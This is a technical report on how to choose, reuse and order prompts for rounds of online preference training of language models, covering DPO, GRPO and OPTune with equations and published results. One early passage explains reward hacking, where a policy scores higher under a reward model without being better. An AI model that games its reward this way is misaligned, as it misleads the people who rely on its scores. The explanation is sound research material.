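# Choosing prompts for each round of online preference optimization

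## What happens in one round, and what the prompts decide

Online preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. It is part of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training comes next and requires only judgements that one answer is better than another, which are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. In each round of online training, the current model answers a set of prompts, a judge compares the answers, and an update makes the preferred ones more likely.

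In this report, a prompt is any input the model has to answer during training, from a one-line question to a long task with tools. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The judge can compare only answers to prompts in the round, so every round starts with choosing the prompts.

### The steps of a round

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a complete recipe, which serves well as a concrete case.

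1. Choose the prompts. The team built a prompt pool, the full stock from which each round's batch comes, out of six public datasets. They used 60,000 of these prompts in three rounds of 20,000.
2. Sample answers. The current policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, or 160,000 answers a round.
3. Judge them. A reward model, which is a separate model trained on earlier preference data, gave every answer a numerical score.
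4. Form preference pairs. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt became its pair, with a label for the better one. The team dropped the pair if the two answers were identical.
5. Update the policy. The team trained for two passes over the pairs gathered so far, starting from the previous round's model, and then began the next round.

Depending on the team, the judge can be a person, a second language model or a program that checks the answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a checking program for mathematics problems and paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. If the answers to a problem were all correct or all incorrect, they could not form a pair and skipped the problem. This happened to roughly half of the problems in each batch. A prompt can therefore require a full set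 of generated answers without contributing to the update.

### The objective and the DPO loss

The update is meant to raise the reward of the policy's answers without letting the policy move too far from where it started. Written out, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

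Here $x$ is a prompt, and $d(x)$ is its frequency in the distribution of training prompts $d$. An answer is $y$, the probability that the policy gives that answer is $\pi(y\mid x)$, and its reward is $r(x,y)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

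The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data. If the policy's answers move further from that data, they can score higher without being better, which is called reward hacking.

For each prompt the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

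The ideal policy gives each answer its reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, if one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They solved the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in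 the subtraction. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so it is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for answers it has made less likely. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is one half while the policy equals the reference, approaches one when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order,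 and falls towards zero once the policy has the order right by a wide margin. Prompts on which the policy already separates good answers from bad ones therefore add little to the update.

### A fixed dataset, large rounds, or new answers at every step

The original DPO makes a single training run over a fixed dataset, whose answers often come from other models. Iterative DPO works in large rounds, as in the recipe above, and samples new answers at the start of each round. Fully online DPO samples new answers at every update. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal version that draws a prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, asks a language model which is better, updates the policy, and repeats. Answers sampled from the current policy are called on-policy.

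In Guo and colleagues' study, human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%. The offline model learned from human labels and the online model from a larger language model's labels, so the freshness of the answers was not the only difference. Lanchantin and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the number of updates, $s$, between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 47.4% before training, 53.7% with offline DPO (where $s$ is infinite), 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates, and 58.7% with a refresh at every update. Working in rounds seems to capture nearly all of the benefit of refreshing at every update, at least for the one 8-billion-parameter model they trained. Staying offline for too long can also make even the preferred answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*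 (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses this "squeezing effect".

Teams also differ on the reference policy. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, whereas *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it each round with the previous round's policy. With a moving reference, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. If every round reached its ideal solution for the same reward, $T$ rounds would have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$.

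"Online" means that the answers are newly sampled, but the prompts can be new or reused. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, divide the pool into equal subsets and use one per round, much as Dong and colleagues do. The standard loop in *OPTune* goes through the entire prompt set every round. For their chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes over the same prompts with newly sampled answers.

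### Why the mix of prompts changes the result

In theory, the mix of prompts should hardly matter. The objective is a sum with one term per prompt, weighted by the prompt's share of training $d(x)$, $J(\pi)=\sum_x d(x)\,J_x(\pi(\cdot\mid x))$. If the policy can set its answers to each prompt independently, it maximizes the sum by maximizing each $J_x$ separately, and a positive weight doesn't change which answer distribution maximizes $J_x$. The solution $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ therefore doesn't depend on $d(x)$, so a prompt has the same ideal answer distribution whether it makes up 1% or 99% of training.

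Rafailov and colleagues derived this solution for a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning the policy can take any form. In practice, however, the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, training stops after a limited number of updates, and some prompts never appear during training.

An invented example shows the size of each effect. Prompt A is an ordinary request that the model should help with, and prompt B is a harmful request that it should refuse. Each prompt has two possible answers, help or refuse, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal policy then has odds of $e^{2}$ to 1 in favour of the right answer, so it refuses B 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers the right answer in 73% of comparisons.

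| Share of A in training | Refusals of B: separate parameters, unlimited training | Refusals of B: separate parameters, 1,000 updates | Refusals of B: one shared parameter, unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 90% | 88% | 88% | 17% |
| 99% | 88% | 71% | 12% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 12% |

With separate parameters and unlimited training, how often B appears doesn't matter, as long as it appears at all. The middle column follows from counting updates. Let $\theta_B$ be the log-odds of refusing B, starting at zero. Each time B comes up, a gradient step of size 1 on the average label adds $\beta(0.73-\sigma(\beta\theta_B))$ to $\theta_B$, which is about 0.12 at first and shrinks afterwards. If B supplies 1% of 1,000 updates, it gets ten such steps, which raise $\theta_B to 0.88, compared with the ideal value of 2.

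In the last column, a single parameter sets the log-odds of helping for both prompts, so the best DPO can do is match the pooled labels. When A's share is 90%, the judge prefers "help" in $0.9\times 0.73+0.1\times 0.27$, or 68%, of all comparisons. The policy that fits this figure helps with each prompt 83% of the time, so it refuses B only 17% of the time. Neither more training nor cleaner labels would correct this.

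A single shared parameter is an extreme case, because a large model can easily tell a recipe from a request for a weapon, but the underlying problem is general. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the closest fit to the true rewards among those the policy's parameters can express, weighting errors by the number of preference pairs for each prompt and pair of answers. These counts therefore determine which errors remain, unless the parameters can express the true rewards exactly.

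The paper's example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. When most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the probability of the first to account for its wins. This lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best one, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the true rewards. The analysis applies to policies that stay close to the reference, and it does not establish how often large models run into such conflicts.

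Prompts that never appear have no term in the loss at all, so generalization alone settles what happens to them. In the bottom row of the table, a model with separate parameters leaves B at the reference value of 50%, while the shared parameter carries over the habit of helping and cuts refusals to 12%. Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. The framework of Ren and Sutherland gives a formula for the spillover, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to models that refuse harmless requests. One update on prompt $x$ changes the next-token log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ by approximately

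$$\Delta\log\pi^t(y\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}^t(x')\,\mathcal{K}^t(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}^t(x,y).$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $t$ numbers the update. $\mathcal{G}^t$ is the correction to the model's raw scores on $x$, as determined by the loss, and $\mathcal{A}^t$ converts changes in raw scores on $x'$ into changes in log-probability. The middle term $\mathcal{K}^t$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the scores on both prompts depend on the same parameters. If it is zero, training on $x$ does not change the log-probabilities on $x'$. If each update on A instead shifted the log-odds of helping with B by half as much as the log-odds of helping with A, training on A alone would cut refusals of B from 50% to 27%. The kernel reflects similarity inside the network, which may differ from what a person would consider similar.

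Experiments on real models show effects in the same direction. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together raised it to 57.3% and also greatly improved chat quality. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 33.3%, while one trained in the reverse order scored 54.7%. The losses can't be attributed to the prompts alone, because the method of judging answers changed with them: a reward model judged the chat answers and a checking program judged the mathematics.

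### New, repeated or targeted prompts

A developer can choose prompts for the next round in three basic ways. The first is to draw new prompts that the policy has not yet trained on, from users, public datasets or a model that writes them. The second is to repeat earlier prompts, normally with newly sampled answers. The third is to target prompts by scoring candidates on difficulty or the model's uncertainty and keeping those the policy seems likely to learn the most from.

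These choices trade off three demands on resources. Generating answers often takes the most computing time, accounting for 72% of the total in one measurement by Chen and colleagues. Strictly online training adds delays because generation, labelling and updating have to wait for one another. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* therefore proposes generating new answers while the model is still learning from earlier ones.

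Labelling costs depend almost entirely on the judge. A reward model scores answers at almost no cost, while Guo and colleagues considered human feedback at every update "prohibitively expensive" and used a language model instead. Collecting prompts is easy when public datasets cover the intended use, but harder when the prompts must meet special conditions. For their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues had to remove proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, because a checking program could not grade them reliably or training on them encouraged the wrong habits.

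Repeating prompts saves the work of collecting new ones, but the policy must still answer them again if the pairs are to stay on-policy. New prompts widen the range of requests in training, but they require collecting prompts, generating responses and labeling pairs. Targeted selection is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, but it takes more computation. In the setup used in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a cycle with targeted selection took about 20 times as long as one with random selection. The extra time may be reasonable when specialists label every pair by hand, but it is much harder to justify when the judge is a reward model.

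## Fresh prompts or the same prompts again

A developer can reuse a prompt in three ways:

- keep the prompt, but sample new answers from the current policy and judge them again;
- train again on a stored pair, with the old answers and the old label;
- take a prompt from the SFT dataset, where the model has already imitated an example answer to it.

Reusing a stored pair requires no new prompt, generation or labelling, so the only remaining work is the update itself. SFT prompts are convenient because the team has already collected and filtered them.

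A stored pair loses influence on the DPO update as the policy learns it. Its gradient weight falls from one half to 0.12 once the preferred answer leads by 2 points of implicit reward. But if the team replaces the reference policy with the current one each round, implicit rewards restart at zero. The stored pair then regains its weight of one half and pushes the policy further in a direction it has already learned. New answers avoid this problem because they come from the current policy, so mistakes it has learned to avoid will rarely appear in the new pairs.

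### How much a repeated prompt is worth

The statistics of clustered samples give a rough estimate. Suppose a batch has $N$ pairs, with $m$ pairs for each distinct prompt. The gradients of the pairs vary because prompts differ (variance $V_p$) and because answers and labels for the same prompt differ (variance $V_a$). The variance of the average gradient is then

$$\frac{m\,V_p+V_a}{N}.$$

For a fixed number of pairs, the average is most precise when every pair has its own prompt. If, for example, differences between prompts accounted for a fifth of the total variance, 60,000 pairs from 20,000 prompts would give an average about as precise as 43,000 pairs with a different prompt each. If the 60,000 pairs came from 1,000 prompts, the average would be only about as precise as one from 4,700 such pairs.

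The formula assumes a fixed policy, but in online training the policy changes between rounds, so it can learn something from new answers to an old prompt that it could not learn from the earlier ones. The disadvantage of repeating prompts may therefore be smaller than the formula suggests.

### Prompt schedules in published recipes

Multi-round recipes follow no common rule. Dong and colleagues used 20,000 new prompts in each of three rounds. They describe every update as training on the whole history of pairs, but it is unclear how often they reused old pairs. They started each round from the previous round's model instead of the SFT model, which halved the training time without hurting performance. Retraining on the whole history would mean going through 120,000 pairs in total (20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000), while training on each round's pairs only in that round would mean 60,000,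 or half as many.

Lan and colleagues give each round its own subset of the pool, although their pseudocode draws every prompt from the full set. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also samples each round's prompts from one fixed dataset, then samples new answers from the latest policy. Prompts sampled this way can repeat across rounds by chance. If each of three rounds takes a random third of the pool, about 30% of the prompts never appear and 26% appear more than once. Splitting the pool into three separate subsets uses every prompt exactly once. Chen and colleagues instead kept the same 48,000 prompts for every round.

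Two recent open recipes run a single round of DPO and use no answers from the model being trained. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, one round of DPO on 200,000 prompts, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. For DPO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. About 166,000 of the DPO prompts came from the SFT data of a sister model, Olmo 3 Instruct, and the other 34,000 came from two datasets that the team had not used in SFT.

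*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. The developers trained it on preference pairs that the Olmo team had released, so both the prompts and the answers were old. Ordinary DPO on these pairs made the model less accurate than it was after SFT. The same recipe did not reduce a conventional model's accuracy in this way, and the problem went away when the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks. The stored pairs were evidently still useful to a model that had written none of the answers.

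### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

Some of the most detailed experiments on prompt choice come from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Tülu 3 used a single round of DPO, mostly on answers from other models, so its results are only indirect evidence about online training.

They first increased the number of distinct prompts, with one pair of answers for each, and scores rose on several benchmarks. They then tried adding pairs without adding prompts, using UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. They compared one pair per prompt with sets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs formed from the same answers. The largest set did about as well on average as the original 64,000 pairs, but scores fell slightly on tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and chat.

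This result is unsurprising because four answers form only six pairs, and the largest set contains nearly all of them. If the judge's ratings rank the answers from best to worst, the three comparisons between adjacent answers determine the other three. The experiment therefore shows that recombining old answers adds little, but it does not test new answers to old prompts.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling language models, comes closer to such a test. It describes a repeated cycle of SFT and DPO in which the best model so far helps improve the data for the next cycle. In early experiments, the developers added repeated prompts with extra answers sampled at different temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is). Performance declined slightly, and they recommend diverse, unique prompts instead. However, they give no scores for this experiment, and changing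 the temperature also changed the kind of answers in the dataset.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of answers per prompt and the number of prompts separately. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy directly from a reward model's scores. Most of the benefit of extra answers came from moving from one answer per prompt to four. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks was 50.7 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it was 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality, scores dropped markedly with sixteen answers. The number of updates stayed the same, so sixteen answers required four times as much generation as four.

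The same team then trained on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but benchmark scores levelled off early. The experiment can't establish whether new prompts are better than repeated ones, because the number of updates grew with the number of prompts and no comparison run repeated a smaller set. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding newly collected prompts lowered performance. The Olmo developers found that stopping DPO early was important, so they tune the size of the preference dataset.

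Hou and colleagues did compare datasets of equal size when training reward models. From a set of 11,000 mathematics questions, they could get about 55,000 examples by using all the questions with five solutions each, or an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each. Using more questions consistently produced a better reward model than using more solutions per question. This may carry over to DPO, which also fits a reward to labelled answers, although their labels marked each solution as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers.

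### Prompts the model has already seen in SFT

Tülu 3 also tested whether DPO prompts should be new to the model. It compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT data with prompts from the same source datasets that had been left out of SFT. The unused prompts did slightly better, but the best overall mixes combined both. In the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 134,000 of the 271,000 pairs had prompts taken directly from the SFT data.

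WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The developers concluded that adding only the WildChat prompts already used in SFT was better than adding used and unused prompts together. Their results support this only weakly, because the mix with the used prompts appears twice, with different scores. The table shows average benchmark scores for mixes that differ only in whether they include prompts from UltraFeedback.

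| WildChat prompts in the mix | With UltraFeedback prompts | Without UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.83 | 61.59 |
| Used in SFT | 62.27 and 61.25 | – |
| Not used in SFT | – | 61.76 |
| Both | 61.55 | – |

With UltraFeedback prompts in the mix, adding the used WildChat prompts raised the average by 0.4 points according to one entry and lowered it by 0.6 according to the other. The used prompts did better than both kinds together only if the higher entry is correct. Adding unused prompts to a mix without UltraFeedback raised the average by 0.2 points. These differences are small, given that five SFT runs of the same model that differed only in random seed spanned 0.3 points. The amount of data may also matter, since the final datasets contain 82,783 unused WildChat prompts and only 17,207 used ones. These results do not support a general rule for or against reusing SFT prompts.

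*Olmo 3* helps explain why such prompts can remain useful. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on the preferred answers from the preference dataset lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from comparing better and worse answers when it could no longer gain from imitating the better ones. An SFT prompt can therefore be worth reusing if it comes with a new comparison.

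### New answers to old prompts

Generating new answers to old prompts seems to help. Tülu 3 took the prompts from three public preference datasets, generated new answers with its own set of models, and had GPT-4o judge them. DPO worked better on the new pairs than on the original ones. Because the answering models and the judge changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The nearest controlled test of repetition comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The team held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct problems:

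$$D_{\text{unique}}\times\tau=D_{\text{total}},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of times each problem appears. With a total of 50,000 uses, for instance, $\tau=25$ would mean 2,000 different problems. All the subsets had the same spread of difficulty, every run moved from easier to harder problems, and the policy wrote new answers each time. Accuracy on held-out problems showed no significant loss up to 25 repetitions. At 100 repetitions, the models clearly overfitted.

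This is much better than the clustering formula suggests. One possible reason is that mathematics problems resemble one another, so a second problem adds less than a second chat prompt on a new subject would. The changing policy may also keep the old problems informative. The experiment could not detect a loss of coverage elsewhere, because the test set came from the same distribution as the training problems. Tan and colleagues found more generally that training on mathematics barely improved programming or science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. The 47 passes that Lanchantin and colleagues made over 1,000 chat prompts fall between the safe and harmful values of $\tau$, but there is no reason to expect the same limits for chat.

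A developer can also mix repeated and new prompts in each batch. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, tested this for reinforcement learning on mathematics, again with new answers every time. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at each problem in a batch.
2. Problems that it solves in 25% to 75% of attempts enter a buffer.
3. After a wait of ten steps, a problem in the buffer can return, up to 15 times in total.
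4. Up to 75% of each batch comes from the buffer, and the rest comes from the ordinary dataset.

If a share $\epsilon_t$ of the prompts at step $t$ comes from the buffer, the distribution of training prompts is $(1-\epsilon_t)D_{\text{fresh}}+\epsilon_t D_{\text{buf},t}$. Without the fresh prompts, nothing in training would stop the policy from forgetting problems it already solves, and it would never retry problems that were too hard at first.

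Accuracy rose faster at first with a buffer that reuses problems than with ordinary sampling, but the two methods ended up level. Baroian and Berger attribute the lack of a lasting gain to reusing problems too aggressively. The early gain can't be attributed to repetition alone, because the buffer also selects problems of medium difficulty.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of reusing prompts across rounds of preference training. A test would keep the judge, the number of pairs and the number of updates the same across runs. One run would use 20,000 new prompts in each of three rounds, and another would use the same 20,000 prompts in all three, with new answers each time. A third run would train three times on the stored pairs from the first round, to show how much of the benefit comes from new answers. The new prompts could come from people or, as in a method called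 eva, from a language model.

### Reusing stored answers to save time

The effect of repeating stored data depends on the kind of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for SFT on long reasoning examples, many passes over a few examples worked better than fewer passes over many, with the same number of updates. In preference training, however, stored answers gradually become less typical of what the policy would write, so a team has to work out how many it can keep before this matters.

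Chen and colleagues studied this for online DPO. Their method, OPTune, trains on all the prompts in every round but generates new answers for only some of them:

1. Rank the prompts by the reward of their current answers.
2. Sample two new answers for the lowest-ranked fraction $\rho$ of the prompts.
3. Keep the stored pairs for all the others.
4. Update the policy on the combined set and rank the prompts again.

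The main version also weights each pair's loss by $\sigma(\beta_2(r_w-r_l))$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers and $\beta_2$ is a constant. Pairs with a larger difference in reward therefore count for more.

Generation took 71.8% of the time in a normal round, so a round in which OPTune generates new answers for only a fraction $\rho$ of the prompts takes $1-0.718(1-\rho)$ times as long. Such a round is 1.27 times as fast as a normal one when $\rho=0.7$ and 1.56 times as fast when $\rho=0.5$, which matches the range the team reports. The first round still needs new answers to every prompt, so over one full round and three shorter ones, the speedup at $\rho=0.5$ falls to 1.37.

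The savings could be greater for models that write long answers. Chen and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3*, answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 14 times as much computation for generation as for training. If the training method could use stored answers, halving generation would cut that model's total computation by about 47%.

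Whether regenerating only some of the answers lowers quality depends on the test. On 300 chat prompts judged by GPT-4, regenerating the lowest-reward 50% or 70% of answers did about as well as regenerating all of them, while regenerating the same share chosen at random did clearly worse. Other tests, shown below for the models after the final round, give different results.

| Prompts with new answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average of four benchmarks |
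|---|---|---|
| All | 15.43% | 56.82 |
| Lowest-reward 70% | 16.45% | 57.65 |
| Random 70% | 15.39% | 57.27 |
| Lowest-reward 50% | 15.63% | 56.91 |
| Random 50% | 15.28% | 57.31 |

AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test with 805 prompts. A win rate near 15% therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so none of these differences is convincing. On the four benchmarks, which cover knowledge, truthfulness, common sense and mathematics, the random half scored higher than both the lowest-reward half and full regeneration. In a human study of only 50 prompts, OPTune beat random selection in 24% of cases and lost in 15%, with the rest tied. The evidence that random reuse is harmful thus comes mainly from one chat test.

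The argument for choosing low-reward prompts rests on a separate measurement by Chen and colleagues. They split the prompts into halves by the reward of the preferred answer in one round, then calculated how much each half contributed to the reward gain in the next. The lower-reward half contributed 68.6%, and they concluded that prompts with low rewards have more to gain from new answers.

Regression to the mean would produce some of this difference even if every prompt had the same potential for improvement. A prompt's reward depends partly on which answers the policy happened to sample. The lower half contains many prompts with unlucky samples, whose next answers will usually score higher even if the policy has not changed. The upper half contains many with lucky samples, whose next answers will usually score lower.

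A simple model indicates how large the effect could be. Let rewards be normally distributed across prompts with standard deviation $s$, and let training raise every prompt's expected reward by the same amount $g$. Let $c$ be the correlation between the rewards of two separate sets of answers from the same policy. The lower half starts about $0.8s$ below the average and, on resampling, recovers a fraction $1-c$ of that gap. Its share of the total gain is then

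$$\frac{1}{2}+0.4\,(1-c)\,\frac{s}{g}.$$

A correlation of 0.77 is enough to produce the whole 68.6% if the average gain is half a standard deviation, as is a correlation of 0.91 if the gain is a fifth of a standard deviation. The published analysis gives neither the correlation nor the size of the gain relative to the spread, so the contribution of regression to the mean is unknown. It could easily be measured by sampling a second set of answers from the unchanged policy and seeing how much the lower half improves.

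The selection rule can still be useful despite regression to the mean, because keeping the stored pairs of lucky prompts means keeping unusually good answers, which could be valuable to train on. But some of these answers will have scored well only because the reward model made a mistake. OPTune keeps them until other prompts overtake theirs in the ranking, so the policy may train on the same mistake for several rounds. Some prompts may also score low however good their answers are, and the method will keep generating new answers for them. Random reuse saves just as much time without favouring the reward model's mistakes, so it is a sensible baseline for any more selective rule.

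## Choosing and ordering prompts by difficulty

OPTune ranks prompts by reward to decide which answers to regenerate. Other teams use similar scores to choose which prompts to train on, and some use them to build a curriculum, which usually orders prompts from easy to hard. Published advice conflicts on the prompts where the model scores worst. Experiments with DPO favour dropping them, while a large study with PPO got better results by adding them. The conflict arises partly because a low score can mean different things.

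### Three ways to score a prompt

Suppose the policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt $x$, and the judge gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$. Three scores are in common use:

- The mean reward, $\bar r(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$. Teams that use it treat a low mean as a sign of a difficult prompt.
- The gap between the best and worst answers, $\Delta(x)=\max_i r_i-\min_i r_i$. It measures how much the answers differ in quality, not how good they are.
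- The pass rate, $k/N$, where $k$ is the number of correct answers. It requires answers that a program can check.

When every answer either passes or fails, the pass rate $p$ is the mean reward and also determines the variance of the rewards, $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at one half. With a reward model, the mean score does not determine the variance. Eight answers with a high mean score may have nearly identical scores or very different ones, so a rule that works for pass rates may not work for mean rewards.

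### Why answers that score alike teach little

GRPO compares each answer with the average for its prompt, so a prompt whose answers all score the same adds nothing to the update. With pass/fail rewards, the probability of this is $p^N+(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the pass rate and $N$ is the number of answers. For eight answers, the probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, but 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%.

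Prompts that a model always fails or always passes are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training. The model failed every attempt at 34.3% of the problems and passed every attempt at 17.1%. With random sampling, about half of the answers would have been to problems from which the model learns nothing. Among the rest, problems with a pass rate near 50% have the most influence on training. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that the average strength with which GRPO reinforces or discourages an answer is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This strength is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%.

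Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a similar result for rewards on a continuous scale. Let $V$ be the variance of the rewards among a prompt's answers at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO need time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the reward by a given amount, so if $V$ is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. They also showed, for a simplified policy, that a reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's answers but similar rewards to another's, so a difficulty score from an earlier model may be out of date.

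The proof does not cover DPO, whose loss depends on which answer won but not by how much. Near-ties cause a different problem for DPO. If a person judges the answers and follows the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins 55% of the time at a reward gap of 0.2 and 95% at a gap of 3, so the average initial push towards the better answer is nine times as strong for the wider gap. If a reward model judges the answers, the higher-scoring one always wins. DPO then starts by pushing equally hard on both pairs, and on the near-tie it may learn only the reward model's errors. OPTune reduces this problem by weighting pairs by their reward difference.

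A pass rate near 50% also matters less for DPO than for GRPO. In DPO, a prompt needs only one correct and one incorrect answer to form a pair, and every pair starts with the same weight. With eight answers per prompt, a 20% pass rate yields a pair 83% of the time, compared with 99% for a 50% pass rate.

### Mean rewards are not comparable across prompts

Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant $f(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves that difference unchanged:

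$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+f(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and comparing responses to the same prompt can't reveal it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the constant doesn't affect the optimal policy either, because the factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels.

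Suppose two reward models are used to rank two prompts by difficulty, and each model scores the same four answers to each prompt. The models give the same scores for prompt A, but the second scores every answer to prompt B 4 points higher than the first does.

| Prompt and reward model | Rewards | Mean | Gap | Chance that the best answer beats the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both models | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 95% |
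| B, first model | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| B, second model | 4, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 65% |

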